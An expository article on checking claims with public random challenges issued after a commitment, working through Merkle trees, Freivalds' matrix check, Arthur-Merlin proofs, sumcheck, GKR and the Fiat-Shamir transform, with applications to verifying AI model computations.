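# Public challenges issued after commitment: checking claims without secret randomness, from interactive proofs to AI training

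## What is a public challenge after commitment?

A public challenge after commitment is a way of checking a claim. The party making the claim first commits to it, so that it can no longer be changed. The checking party then picks at random what to test and announces the pick publicly. The pick only has to be unknown while the claim can still change. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when the mathematician László Babai defined proofs in which the checking party shows every coin it flips, and engineers now use it to audit computations that one company runs for another. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, applied it to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In their method, a service commits to the values that pass between all the parts of a computation, and only then learns which parts it has to prove. A newer question is whether the same procedure can support claims about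 how a developer trained a model.

The prover makes a claim and answers questions about it. The verifier checks the claim while doing less work or having less information than the prover. In a typical case, a cloud provider (the prover) runs a program on a customer's data, and the customer (the verifier) wants to know that the answer is right without rerunning the program.

Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016), in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*, state what such a protocol must achieve as two probabilities. Completeness with bound c means that, for every true claim, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least c. Soundness with bound s means that, for every false claim and whatever strategy the prover follows, the verifier accepts with probability at most s. Their default values are 2/3 and 1/3, and repetition can reduce the error. The soundness error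 is the highest probability with which a false claim is accepted. This probability depends on the protocol's coin flips, not on how often provers cheat. An error of one in a thousand therefore does not mean that one accepted claim in a thousand is false, since every accepted claim is false if every prover cheats.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

A commitment is a short published value that prevents the owner of some data from changing it later. It is usually made with a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A prover can publish the hash of a file and hand over the file later. The verifier then hashes the file and checks that the result matches the published hash.

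A commitment is binding if its owner cannot open it to two different values, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the data until the owner opens it. A bare hash is binding but may not be hiding, because anyone who suspects that the data is one of a few thousand possible values can hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the owner adds a long random string to the data before hashing and keeps the string secret until opening the commitment. A public challenge requires the commitment to be binding, but it needs to be hiding only if the prover has something to protect.

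A commitment does not show that the committed data are correct. In the protocol of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to the trace of a neural network's computation and then answers random queries about it. The queries have to detect cheating because, as the paper points out, a cheating prover can commit to an invented trace.

If the data form a long list, the prover will want to open single entries without sending the rest. A Merkle tree makes this possible. Take a list of four entries, 20, 21, 43 and 50, and a hash function H. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

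```
h1 = H(20)   h2 = H(21)   h3 = H(43)   h4 = H(50)
h12 = H(h1, h2)           h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The prover publishes only the last value, the Merkle root. To open the third entry, it sends 43 together with h4 and h12. The verifier computes H(43), hashes the result with h4, hashes that with h12, and compares the final hash with the published root. To open the third entry as 44 instead, the prover would need to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path. The opening also fixes the entry's position, because the verifier combines the hashes in a set order.

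An opening needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, which makes two for four entries and 20 for a million. At 32 bytes per hash, 20 hashes take 640 bytes. Entries this short are easy to guess, so someone who sees h4 in the opening could test guesses against it and find the neighboring entry, 50. A prover who wants to keep the other entries hidden adds a separate random string to every entry before hashing it. Merkle trees are now ordinary infrastructure. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) specifies such openings, called inclusion proofs, for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (IETF, 2026), a draft from the body that sets Internet standards, puts the inclusion proof in the certificate itself.

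### Freivalds' check

The smallest useful example of this pattern is a test for matrix products that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, while multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only n². After receiving a matrix C and the claim that AB = C, the verifier draws a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This requires multiplying a matrix by a column three times, without ever computing AB.

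Let A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]], which both parties know. The true product is [[19,22],[43,50]]. The prover claims C = [[20,21],[43,50]] instead. There are four possible columns r, each as likely as the others:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | passes |
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (20,43) | fails |
| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (21,50) | fails |
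| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,93) | passes |

The false claim passes the check for two of the four possible draws, so the error is 1/2. The prover had moved one unit from the second number in the top row to the first. Multiplying by the column (1,1) adds the two numbers, so the result doesn't change and the check misses the error.

A false claim that AB = C passes the check with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. Alexandrova and Lei (2013) give the proof in *CSE525*, lecture notes from a University of Washington course. If the claim is false, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Once every coordinate of r except the j-th has been drawn, row i of Dr equals d times the missing coordinate plus a known number. This sum is zero for at most one value of that coordinate, and the last coin flip hits that value with probability at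 most 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses the same argument for a matrix product that a language model has proposed.

With a commitment, the prover first publishes the hash of C. The verifier then flips two coins and publishes the result as r. The prover sends C, and the verifier checks it against the hash and then compares A(Br) with Cr. If the coins give (1,0), the prover can see that its claim will fail and which other false matrix would have passed, but it can't switch to that matrix because the hash would not match.

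If the prover sees r before committing to C, it can always find a false C that passes. If r is (1,0), the test ignores the second column of C, so [[19,0],[43,0]] passes. If r is (0,1), the test ignores the first column. If r is (1,1), the prover can move any amount from one entry of a row to the other, and if r is (0,0), every matrix passes. The error therefore rises from 1/2 to 1. Using more vectors hardly helps if the prover knows them in advance. For any t known vectors with t smaller than n, some nonzero row has a zero product with all of them, and the prover can add that row to any row of the true product undetected. The verifier would need n independent vectors to prevent this, and checking with that many takes as much work as the multiplication it wanted to avoid.

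The proof of the 1/2 bound requires D to be fixed before r is drawn, but it doesn't depend on what the prover learns later. Once the prover has committed to C, the only columns that would let it pass are (0,0) and (1,1), and publishing r doesn't change them. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a version of the check for a protected hardware module. The module freezes the candidate product, which determines the error matrix, and only then derives the challenge vectors. The design also keeps these vectors secret, but its bound follows from their being random and independent of an error matrix that is already fixed.

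Sometimes the prover also sends replies after it has seen r, and the commitment does not protect these as it protects C. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the prover returns Br, A(Br) and Cr, and a checker recomputes all three with exact arithmetic. Other protocols replace the recomputation with a check that takes less computation, but the verifier always needs a way to test the reply against the committed data.

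Repeating the check with t independent vectors, all drawn after the commitment, lowers the probability that a false claim passes to at most (1/2)^t, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten vectors and less than one in a million for twenty. The verifier can publish all t vectors at once, since the claim does not change between checks. For matrices with 10,000 rows, twenty checks take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the school method. Drawing the coordinates from a larger set lowers the error more per vector. If the arithmetic runs modulo a prime p and each coordinate can take any of the p values, one vector has an error of at most 1/p, as *Maverick* (2026), a design for verifying language-model inference, notes. With s vectors, the error is at most 1/p^s. In *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2022) reduces the whole challenge to a single random number by using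 its successive powers as the coordinates, which gives an error of at most n/p.

### Five conditions

The small example depends on five conditions, and breaking any one of them lets a false product pass the check more often than the 1/2 bound allows.

1. The commitment binds. A prover who can open one commitment in two ways waits for r and opens the convenient one. With a hash, binding rests on the assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, so soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call such a protocol an argument and reserve the word proof for protocols that withstand unlimited power.

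2. The commitment covers everything that matters. In the example both parties knew A and B from the start. Had the prover been free to name A after seeing r = (1,0), it could have replaced the top row (1,2) with (4,0), and the false C would have passed. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* raises the same danger for its own module, which could verify one product and later use another if it did not also bind the inputs. For a language model the list is long. Lim and Yong commit to the input and output of every part of the computation, and they add that a registry must also pin down such things as the tokenizer's version and the rule for choosing the next word.

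3. The challenge is unpredictable until the commitment is complete. Partial knowledge already does damage. A prover who learns only the first of the two coins in advance passes for certain when it shows 0, by falsifying the first column, and half the time when it shows 1. The error rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

4. Neither side can steer the challenge. A prover with influence over r will push it towards (0,0) or (1,1), and so will a verifier who colludes with the prover. This matters most to outsiders. Someone who reads a record of the exchange cannot tell from the record alone whether the prover knew r beforehand. Lim and Yong let the challenge come from the auditor or from a public source of randomness, and they ask for authenticated evidence of the order of events, because a time stamp on the random value does not show when the commitment became final.

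5. The challenge is used once, for one commitment to one claim. A verifier who recycles a published r hands the next prover the answer in advance. The prover can cheat in the other direction by registering several versions of the same claim and choosing among them afterwards. Three false matrices are enough here, one that passes when the two coins agree, one with an error only in the first column and one with an error only in the second: whatever r comes up, at least one of them passes. Lim and Yong therefore require exactly one accepted commitment for each request. They also treat a refusal to answer as an outcome of its own. If a refusal merely led to a fresh attempt, a prover could walk away from every bad draw, and after k attempts its chance of success would be 1 − (1/2)^k.

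### What has to stay secret

In the example, r has to be secret only until the commitment arrives. The verifier can easily ensure this by choosing r at random after that point, so that there is no value to steal beforehand.

Other checks need a secret that lasts. *Maverick* notes that Freivalds' check saves no work when the claim concerns a matrix times a single column, since computing the answer directly also takes about n² steps. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a protocol for running a model partly on an untrusted machine, does some of the checking work in advance. The trusted party draws k random rows Z and computes V = ZW, where W is the matrix that the untrusted machine will apply. When an answer comes back, the trusted party multiplies it by Z and compares the result with V times the input, which takes on the order of kn steps. Because Z exists before the answer does, the trusted party must hide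 it from the untrusted machine until the answer arrives, and cannot publish it afterward if it wants to use Z again. The verdicts also reveal a little about the secret. In the 2 × 2 example, a prover whose false C has passed knows that the two hidden coins agree.

Interactive proofs can also use lasting secrets. *6.841 Advanced Complexity*, Sastry's (2003) notes on a lecture by Madhu Sudan, describes a test for whether two graphs differ in which the prover has to guess the result of the verifier's hidden coin flip. However, Goldreich and Leshkowitz recount that public coins can replace hidden ones in any interactive proof.

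The prover's replies can reveal its confidential data. Suppose that B holds the weights of a commercial model. Publishing r = (1,0) reveals nothing about B, but a reply that contains Br = (5,7) reveals its whole first column, and n independent challenges would reveal all of it. Keeping r secret would not prevent this, because the verifier knows r and receives the replies. A hiding commitment alone gives the verifier no matrix to multiply, so, as Lim and Yong observe, an auditor cannot use it to run Freivalds' check on secret weights. The auditor needs openings, the weights themselves or another kind of proof. Their main protocol does not require the verifier to hold the weights, but it is not a zero-knowledge proof, which would show a statement to be true and reveal nothing else. They warn that the protocol's messages may leak information about the weights.

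## What can a verifier check without secret coins?

Goldwasser and Sipser proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (1986) that a verifier who shows every coin it flips can check the same kinds of claims as one who hides its coins. The result is surprising because some protocols, such as the standard test of whether two graphs are not isomorphic, seem to work only if the prover doesn't know the verifier's flips.

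### A proof that depends on a hidden coin

A graph is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renumbering. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder. The obvious proof shows that each of the n! ways to renumber n points fails, and 20 points already give more than two billion billion ways. No known method gives a short written proof for every non-isomorphic pair.

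A short conversation is enough, however. Bun (2023), in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, describes it for two graphs G0 and G1 that both parties know:

1. The verifier flips a coin c, which gives 0 or 1, and picks a random renumbering π.
2. It renumbers the graph Gc with π and sends the result, H. It keeps c and π to itself.
3. The prover replies with a guess c′.
4. The verifier accepts if c′ = c.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, H is a random renumbering of both, so it contains no information about c, and any guess at c is right half the time. The soundness error is 1/2, as in Freivalds' check, and repetition lowers it in the same way.

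If the prover sees c, it can send c back and pass every time, so the error rises from 1/2 to 1. Seeing π is just as bad, because the prover can undo the renumbering and see which graph comes out. A commitment doesn't help, because the prover's claim is already fixed by the two public graphs, and the correct answer to the challenge is c itself. In Freivalds' check, the verifier can publish its random column r because r only determines which test is run, and the prover's committed matrix either passes that test or fails.

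### Arthur-Merlin games

Babai's public-coin proofs are called Arthur-Merlin games. Arthur is the verifier, a king with limited computing power, and Merlin is the prover, a wizard who can compute anything. Beame (2016) points out in *Interactive Proofs* that Merlin can work out his best reply to every possible flip in advance, but he doesn't learn the outcome until Arthur sends it. Arthur needs to send only his coin flips, since Merlin can compute anything Arthur would derive from them.

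The order of the letters in a game's name is the order in which the players move. In an MA game, Merlin sends a proof, and Arthur then flips coins to check it. Freivalds' check has this form, with the matrix C as the proof. In an AM game, Arthur flips his coins first, and Merlin replies.

Every claim with an MA proof also has an AM proof, but Arthur has to do more work when Merlin sees the coins first. Suppose the proof is p bits long. Arthur repeats his check until each particular false proof passes with probability at most 1/2^(2p). Only 2^p different proofs exist, so the probability that any false proof passes is at most 2^p/2^(2p), or 1/2^p. Merlin can then see the coins before he chooses his proof, because there is almost never a false proof that passes. If a single check has an error of 1/2, Arthur needs 2p repetitions, which is 16 billion for a one-gigabyte proof. If Merlin has to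 choose his proof before seeing the coins, twenty repetitions give an error below one in a million.

### Counting instead of guessing

Goldwasser and Sipser removed the hidden coin from the graph test by changing what the prover has to show. In the private-coin version, the set of graphs that the verifier could have sent consists of all the renumberings of G0 and G1. If G0 and G1 are not isomorphic, no graph is a renumbering of both, so the set contains 2·n! graphs. If they are isomorphic, they have the same renumberings, so the set contains only n!. The prover can therefore show that G0 and G1 are not isomorphic by showing that the set is large.

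The count is exact only for graphs without symmetries, meaning renumberings that leave a graph unchanged. Bun corrects for symmetries by counting pairs of a graph and one of its symmetries (including the one that changes nothing). For example, a triangle has only one numbered version, with six symmetries. A path with three points has three versions, depending on which point is in the middle, and each has two symmetries. Together they give 6 + 6 = 12 pairs, which is 2·3!. If both graphs are three-point paths, there are only six pairs.

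To show that a set S has at least K members, the two parties use the set lower bound protocol. It needs a family of hash functions that map each possible member to a string of k bits. These are not the cryptographic hash functions used for commitments. They only have to be pairwise independent, which means that for a randomly drawn function the outputs of any two different inputs are independent and evenly spread. The verifier chooses k so that p = K/2^k lies between 1/4 and 1/2. *Lecture 20* (2025), a set of course notes, describes these steps:

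1. The verifier draws a hash function h and a k-bit target y at random, and sends both.
2. The prover looks for a member of S that h maps to y. It sends the member, with evidence that it belongs to S.
3. The verifier checks the evidence and the hash.

For the graph test, the prover sends a graph H, one of its symmetries, and a renumbering that turns G0 or G1 into H. The verifier can quickly check both the symmetry and the renumbering.

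If S has K members, each of them hits the target with probability 1/2^k, and these probabilities add up to p. The sum double-counts the cases in which two members hit the target, but these have a total probability of at most p²/2. Since p is at most 1/2, an honest prover finds a suitable member with probability at least 3p/4. If S has at most K/2 members, they can hit at most K/2 of the 2^k targets, so the prover succeeds with probability at most p/2, whatever it does. For the triangle and the path, K is 12, and k = 5 gives 32 targets. An honest prover succeeds with probability at least 9/32, while a prover who claims that two paths are different graphs succeeds with probability at most 6/32.

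These two numbers are close together, so the parties run the protocol many times in parallel, and the verifier accepts if the share of successes exceeds a threshold between the two numbers. About 500 runs with a threshold of 7.5/32 reduce both kinds of error to roughly 1% or less.

The prover in this protocol knows everything the verifier knows, including h and y. This doesn't help it cheat, because the two graphs determine the set, and they were fixed before the verifier drew either value. If the prover could choose the graphs after seeing h and y, it could search for an isomorphic pair whose set happens to contain a member that hits the target. In the public version, as in Freivalds' check, the claim therefore comes before the random choice.

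### From one example to every proof

The same idea works for any private-coin proof. *On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (Leshkowitz, 2017) describes it as a change in what the prover asserts. In the new protocol, the prover shows that most sequences of hidden coins would lead the verifier to accept, rather than showing that one random sequence does, as in the original.

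*On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) explains a simple case. The original verifier flips ℓ coins, sends one message and receives one reply, and all its possible messages are equally likely. The prover first claims that there are N possible messages. The parties run the set lower bound protocol on this claim, which leaves them with one message, and the prover gives its reply to it. They then run the protocol again to show that 2^ℓ/N coin sequences produce this message and lead the verifier to accept the reply. This leaves one sequence, which the verifier checks.

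The prover has to defend two numbers whose product is 2^ℓ. If the original protocol has soundness error s, then at most s·2^ℓ sequences lead to acceptance when the claim is false, so the prover has to exaggerate by a factor of at least 1/s overall. It can split the exaggeration between the two numbers, but at least one will be too large by a factor of at least √(1/s). With s = 1/10,000, that factor is at least 100, which the set lower bound protocol detects with high probability.

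If some messages are more likely than others, the prover groups them by how many accepting coin sequences could have produced each one, and the parties work with the group that has the most such sequences in total. In a longer conversation, they repeat this for each message. A private-coin proof with k rounds, where each message counts as a round, becomes a public-coin proof with at most k + 2 rounds. If k is a constant, the parties can shorten the public-coin proof to a single challenge and a single reply.

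### What the conversion costs

Making the coins public mainly adds computation for the honest prover. In the private-coin graph test, the prover must determine which of two graphs matches H, and Bun notes that Babai found a fairly fast algorithm for this problem in 2016. In the public-coin test, the prover must search a huge set for a member that hits a random target. For graphs with 20 points, a plain search goes through about five billion billion candidates. Arnon and Rothblum state that a straightforward implementation of the general conversion takes the prover exponential time.

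Vadhan (2000) proved in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity* that, if one-way functions exist, no black-box method can turn every private-coin proof into a public-coin proof with a comparably fast prover. A black-box method runs the original prover and verifier without using any knowledge of how they work. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Hash commitments need such functions too, so Vadhan's result holds if hash commitments are secure.

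Arnon and Rothblum extended the result to doubly-efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier should take little more time than reading the input. This is the case that matters for outsourced computation. They also proved a rough converse. If one-way functions of a certain type do not exist, essentially every doubly-efficient proof with a small enough soundness error can be converted efficiently.

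Vadhan's theorem doesn't rule out an efficient conversion of a particular protocol. Arnon and Rothblum call the protocols behind the negative results "arguably contrived", and they give a method that works whenever the prover can count how many coin sequences fit the conversation so far. The parties build a complete conversation bit by bit. Suppose the original verifier flips three coins, so there are eight possible sequences. The prover states that five of them lead to a 0 as the next bit and three to a 1. The verifier checks that 5 + 3 = 8, then picks 0 with probability 5/8 and 1 with probability 3/8. They continue until the conversation includes the coins themselves, so only one sequence can fit. The verifier then runs the original check on the complete conversation.

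A prover who inflates one of the counts makes the verifier more likely to follow that branch, where the prover must then account for sequences that don't exist. With exact counts, the soundness error stays the same as in the original protocol. The number of rounds grows from r to 2rm, where m is the number of bits per message, so three rounds of 1,000-bit messages become 6,000 rounds. The method suits protocols whose verifier flips few coins, because the prover can then go through all the sequences. Arnon and Rothblum applied it to a test of whether a graph's vertices can be split into two groups with edges only between the groups, and obtained the first public-coin version with an efficient prover.

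The Goldwasser-Sipser conversion also weakens soundness. According to Leshkowitz, each round shrinks the gap between true and false claims by a factor that grows with the length of the input, so the original protocol must start with a very small error, which usually means repeating it first. The variant she developed with Goldreich loses only a constant factor per round. Both methods use considerably more coins than the original protocol. Leshkowitz also gives a conversion that uses about the same number of coins as the original, but however few rounds the original had, the conversion takes on the order of r/log n rounds, where r is the number of coins and n is the length of the input.

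### The sumcheck protocol

Designers of practical systems avoid this overhead by starting with protocols that never needed secret coins. The most important is the sumcheck protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of zeros and ones. With v variables there are 2^v such inputs, too many for the verifier to compute the sum itself.

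Take g(x, y) = 2x + xy. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100 and 101 counts as 0. These numbers form a field, so we can also divide by any of them except 0. The values of g at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the true sum is 5.

An honest prover claims that the sum is 5. It adds up g over y only and leaves x open, which gives the polynomial g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 5, then draws a random number, say 4, and sends it to the prover. At X = 4 the polynomial equals 20, so the remaining claim is that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 20. The prover sends g(4,Y) = 8 + 4Y. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 20 and draws another random number, say 7. It then computes g(4,7) = 36 itself and compares it with 8 + 4·7.

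A prover who claims 6 has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 6X. The table shows both conversations with the same challenges.

| Step | True claim, 5 | False claim, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends | 5X | 6X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Value at the challenge 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Prover sends | 8 + 4Y | 8 + 8Y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 8 + 12 = 20 | 8 + 16 = 24 |
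| Value at the challenge 7 | 36 | 64 |
| Verifier computes g(4,7) | 36, accepts | 36, rejects |

The polynomials 6X and 5X have the same value only at 0. If the verifier draws 0, which has a probability of 1/101, the false claim becomes a true one and the prover can answer honestly from then on. After any other challenge, the claim is still false, and the prover has one more 1/101 chance in the next round. Its total probability of success is about 1.97%.

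Now suppose the prover knows in advance that the challenge will be 4. It sends 77X + 15, whose values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 92. These add up to 107, which is 6 modulo 101. At 4 the value is 323, which is 20 modulo 101, the same as for the honest polynomial 5X. The remaining claim is therefore true, and the prover is certain to pass. It found the two coefficients by solving two equations, one for the sum and one for the value at 4. This works for every challenge except 51. Since 51 is one half modulo 101, the value there is always half the claimed sum, and the prover can't adjust it separately.

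Each polynomial therefore serves as a commitment. The prover sends it in the clear, so no hash is needed, but it must arrive before the verifier reveals the next challenge. Publishing every round's challenge at the start would remove this protection. Thaler points out more generally that interaction is useless without randomness. If a prover can predict all of the verifier's messages, it can write out the whole conversation by itself and send it as an ordinary written proof.

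For a polynomial with v variables and degree at most d in each, over a field F with |F| elements, the soundness error is at most vd/|F|. To pass with a false claim, the prover must in some round send a wrong polynomial that agrees with the right one at the challenge. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so the probability of this is at most d/|F| in each of the v rounds. In the example, the bound is 2/101, or about 1.98%.

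Real systems use larger fields, often of 2^128 to 2^256 elements. With 30 variables, degree 3 and a field of 2^128 elements, the sum has about a billion terms and the error is below 1 in 10^36. The prover sends 120 numbers, totaling less than 2 kilobytes. The verifier does a small amount of arithmetic per round and computes g at a single point at the end. Until then it needs to know only the degrees of g, and its messages are random numbers.

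Sums of this kind can express a wide range of claims. A formula made of AND, OR and NOT becomes a polynomial if you replace "y AND z" with yz, "y OR z" with y + z − yz, and "NOT y" with 1 − y. Summing the polynomial over all inputs of zeros and ones counts the inputs that make the formula true. Shamir extended this method to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Private-coin proofs can't go beyond this class, so public coins suffice for everything that an efficient verifier can check by talking to a single prover.

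### From a sum to a whole computation

In the proof for formulas, the prover still needs exponential time. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes a protocol for claims that a real computer can prove, such as a server's claim that it has run a program correctly for a client. The protocol, known as GKR after its authors, dates from 2008 and applies sumcheck to a computation layer by layer.

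The computation must be expressed as a layered circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before it. One of Thaler's examples has the inputs 3, 2, 3 and 1. The middle-layer gates compute 3·3 = 9, 2·2 = 4, 2·3 = 6 and 1·1 = 1. The output gates compute 9·4 = 36 and 6·1 = 6.

A real circuit may have millions of outputs, so GKR combines them into one value instead of having the verifier check each separately. Here, the line 36 − 30x passes through the two outputs, 36 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 1. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, and asks the prover to defend the line's value there, which is 88 modulo 101. If the prover had claimed the outputs 36 and 7, its line would be 36 − 29x, which meets the true line only at x = 0, so at x = 5 it would have to defend 93 instead of 88.

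Longer lists work the same way, with more variables. The multilinear extension of a list is the only polynomial that has degree at most one in each variable and takes the listed values when every variable is 0 or 1. If two lists differ in one or more entries, their extensions differ at almost every point if the field is large. Checking the extension at a random point therefore reveals a wrong value anywhere in a layer with high probability.

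The value 88 also follows from the middle layer. The output gates multiply 9 by 4 and 6 by 1, and the line gives them the weights 1 − x and x. At x = 5 this makes −4·36 + 5·6 = −114, which is 88 modulo 101. In general, each value of a layer's extension equals a sum over pairs of gates in the layer before it, with a weight of zero for pairs that no wire brings together. The sumcheck protocol can test such a sum, so the parties go through the circuit from the output to the input:

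1. They start with a claimed value of the current layer's extension at one random point.
2. They run sumcheck on the sum that should produce this value. At the end, the verifier needs the extension of the preceding layer at two random points, and the prover supplies both values.
3. The prover also sends a polynomial that gives the extension along the line through the two points. The verifier checks that it matches both values and picks a random point on the line. This leaves one claim about one point of the preceding layer.

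After the last layer, the remaining claim is about the input. The verifier knows the input and computes the value itself.

A circuit with 100 layers of 2^20 gates each has about 105 million gates. For each layer, the prover sends three numbers in each of 40 rounds of sumcheck, and another 21 numbers for the polynomial along the line. Apart from the output, it sends about 14,100 numbers in total, or 226 kilobytes at 16 bytes each. With a field of 2^128 elements, the error is about 3 in 10^35. In later versions of the protocol, the prover's running time is nearly proportional to the size of the circuit. The original theorem gives a protocol that uses public coins and always accepts true claims, according to Mašková's (2024) handout on *Delegating Computation*.

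The verifier saves work only if the wiring is regular enough for it to compute the weights without going through every gate. Its work also grows with the number of layers, so it saves less on a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Training is also harder to check because it uses rounded floating-point numbers, while the protocol needs exact arithmetic in a field.

Lim and Yong's method has the prover commit to the intermediate values of a computation. GKR doesn't need such a commitment, since the public input already determines what every gate should produce. But the prover must commit to the input if only it knows part of it, such as the weights of a commercial model, because the verifier then can't compute the final value. Thaler describes polynomial commitments, which let the prover fix a polynomial before the challenges are issued and later prove its value at the point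 they select.

Neither protocol protects confidential data by itself. In the small example, the message 5X reveals that the terms with x = 0 add up to 0 and those with x = 1 add up to 5.

### What private coins still buy

Secret coins let a verifier prepare a check in advance that takes little computation to run, as the trusted party in *SLIP-SEC* does with its stored random rows. If the trusted party published the rows and drew new ones for every answer, it would have to multiply them by the whole matrix each time. Thaler lists a similar advantage for some cryptographic arguments, in which the verifier can reuse one secret to check many computations on the same input. Secret coins can also reduce the honest prover's work, as the graph test shows.

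If the verifier reuses a secret, the prover can learn about it by submitting false answers and seeing which ones pass. Suppose the verifier tests every answer with the same secret row of zeros and ones. The prover takes a correct answer and adds 1 to its tenth entry. This false answer passes exactly if the tenth number in the row is 0, so the prover learns that number from the verdict. If it is 0, the prover can falsify the tenth entry of every later answer without being caught. On average, the prover needs only two attempts to find an entry it can falsify this way.

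A larger field makes this attack much harder. If each number in the row can take any of p values, a given error passes with probability at most 1/p, and a rejection rules out only a small part of the possible rows. The probability that at least one of q false answers passes is at most q/p. For p near 2^61 and a billion false answers, that is less than one in two billion. The verifier can also replace the row after the first rejection, though it must then prepare a new one. Secret checks can therefore still be used even though verdicts leak information, but the verifier should choose the parameters carefully.

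The more serious disadvantage is that a private check convinces only the party who ran it. Someone without the secret row can't repeat the test, and publishing the row would make it useless. Even a full record of the graph test proves nothing to an outsider, because anyone can flip a coin, renumber the chosen graph and write down the correct guess next to it, whether or not the two graphs are isomorphic. A private check is therefore enough for a customer who checks a supplier's answers for its own use, but not for an auditor whose findings others have to rely on.

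With public coins, the verifier has no secrets, so anyone can repeat every check using the record. But the record alone doesn't show whether the prover knew a challenge beforehand. For example, a sumcheck conversation that starts with the claim 6, the message 77X + 15 and the challenge 4 passes every test whether or not the prover knew the 4 in advance. Because the verifier's messages are only random numbers, they can come from another source, such as a hash of the prover's messages. The error bounds above assume truly random challenges, though, and a 2025 attack got false claims past a version of GKR that generated its challenges with a hash.

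## Can a hash function issue the challenge?

A hash function can replace the verifier in any protocol where the verifier only sends random numbers. The prover hashes the conversation so far and uses the output as the next challenge. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published this method, called the Fiat-Shamir transform, in 1986. It turns a conversation into a single message that anyone can check later. However, the prover learns each challenge in private, so it can throw away a bad one and start again.

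### Schnorr's identification protocol

Schnorr's protocol lets a prover show that it knows a secret number without revealing it. This example uses arithmetic modulo 23, where the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then repeat, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and its public key is y = 2^7 = 13. With numbers this small, anyone can find the 7 from the list. Real systems use groups with around 2^256 elements and are secure only if nobody can find the exponent, called the discrete logarithm.

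1. The prover picks a random number k, say 5, and sends a = 2^5 = 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The prover sends s = k + cx = 5 + 3·7 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11.

The verifier checks that 2^s = a·y^c. Here 2^4 is 16, and 9·13^3 is also 16 modulo 23.

A cheater who doesn't know x can prepare for one challenge. If it expects c = 6, it first picks a reply, say s = 2, and then solves the equation for a. This gives a = 16, because 16·13^6 = 4 = 2^2. It sends a and passes if the challenge is 6.

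A cheating prover can't prepare for two challenges with the same a, because two correct replies would reveal the secret x. With a = 9, the correct replies to the challenges 3 and 5 are 4 and 7. The replies differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so 2x = 3 modulo 11, which gives x = 7. A prover who doesn't know x can therefore answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges, and passes with probability at most 1/11. The same calculation shows that the prover must keep k secret permanently and never use it twice, although the challenge c can be public once a has arrived.

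### Replacing the verifier

In the Fiat-Shamir transform, the prover computes c itself by hashing the public key 13 and its first message a, then reducing the output modulo 11. It computes s as before and publishes a and s. A verifier recomputes c the same way and checks the same equation. If the prover also includes a document in the hash input, a and s form a digital signature on that document, which was the transform's original purpose.

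Unlike a record of the live protocol, the result can convince outsiders. A forger can still work backward to the conversation 16, 6, 2, but now the hash of 16 must be 6, and the forger can't choose what the hash function returns.

The transform works only for public-coin protocols, because the prover must compute the verifier's messages. If a public hash supplied the hidden coin in the graph test, the prover could compute the coin and send it back. If the verifier kept part of the hash's input secret, the prover couldn't compute the challenge alone, and outsiders couldn't check it. A designer would have to make the coins public with the Goldwasser-Sipser conversion before applying the transform.

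### The random-oracle model

The usual security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary public function that returns a fresh, uniformly random value for each new input and the same value if the input is repeated. The only way to learn an output is to query the function, so a prover has to settle on its first message before it learns the challenge, as it does with a live verifier. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) credits Pointcheval and Stern with the key proof that the transform is secure in this model.

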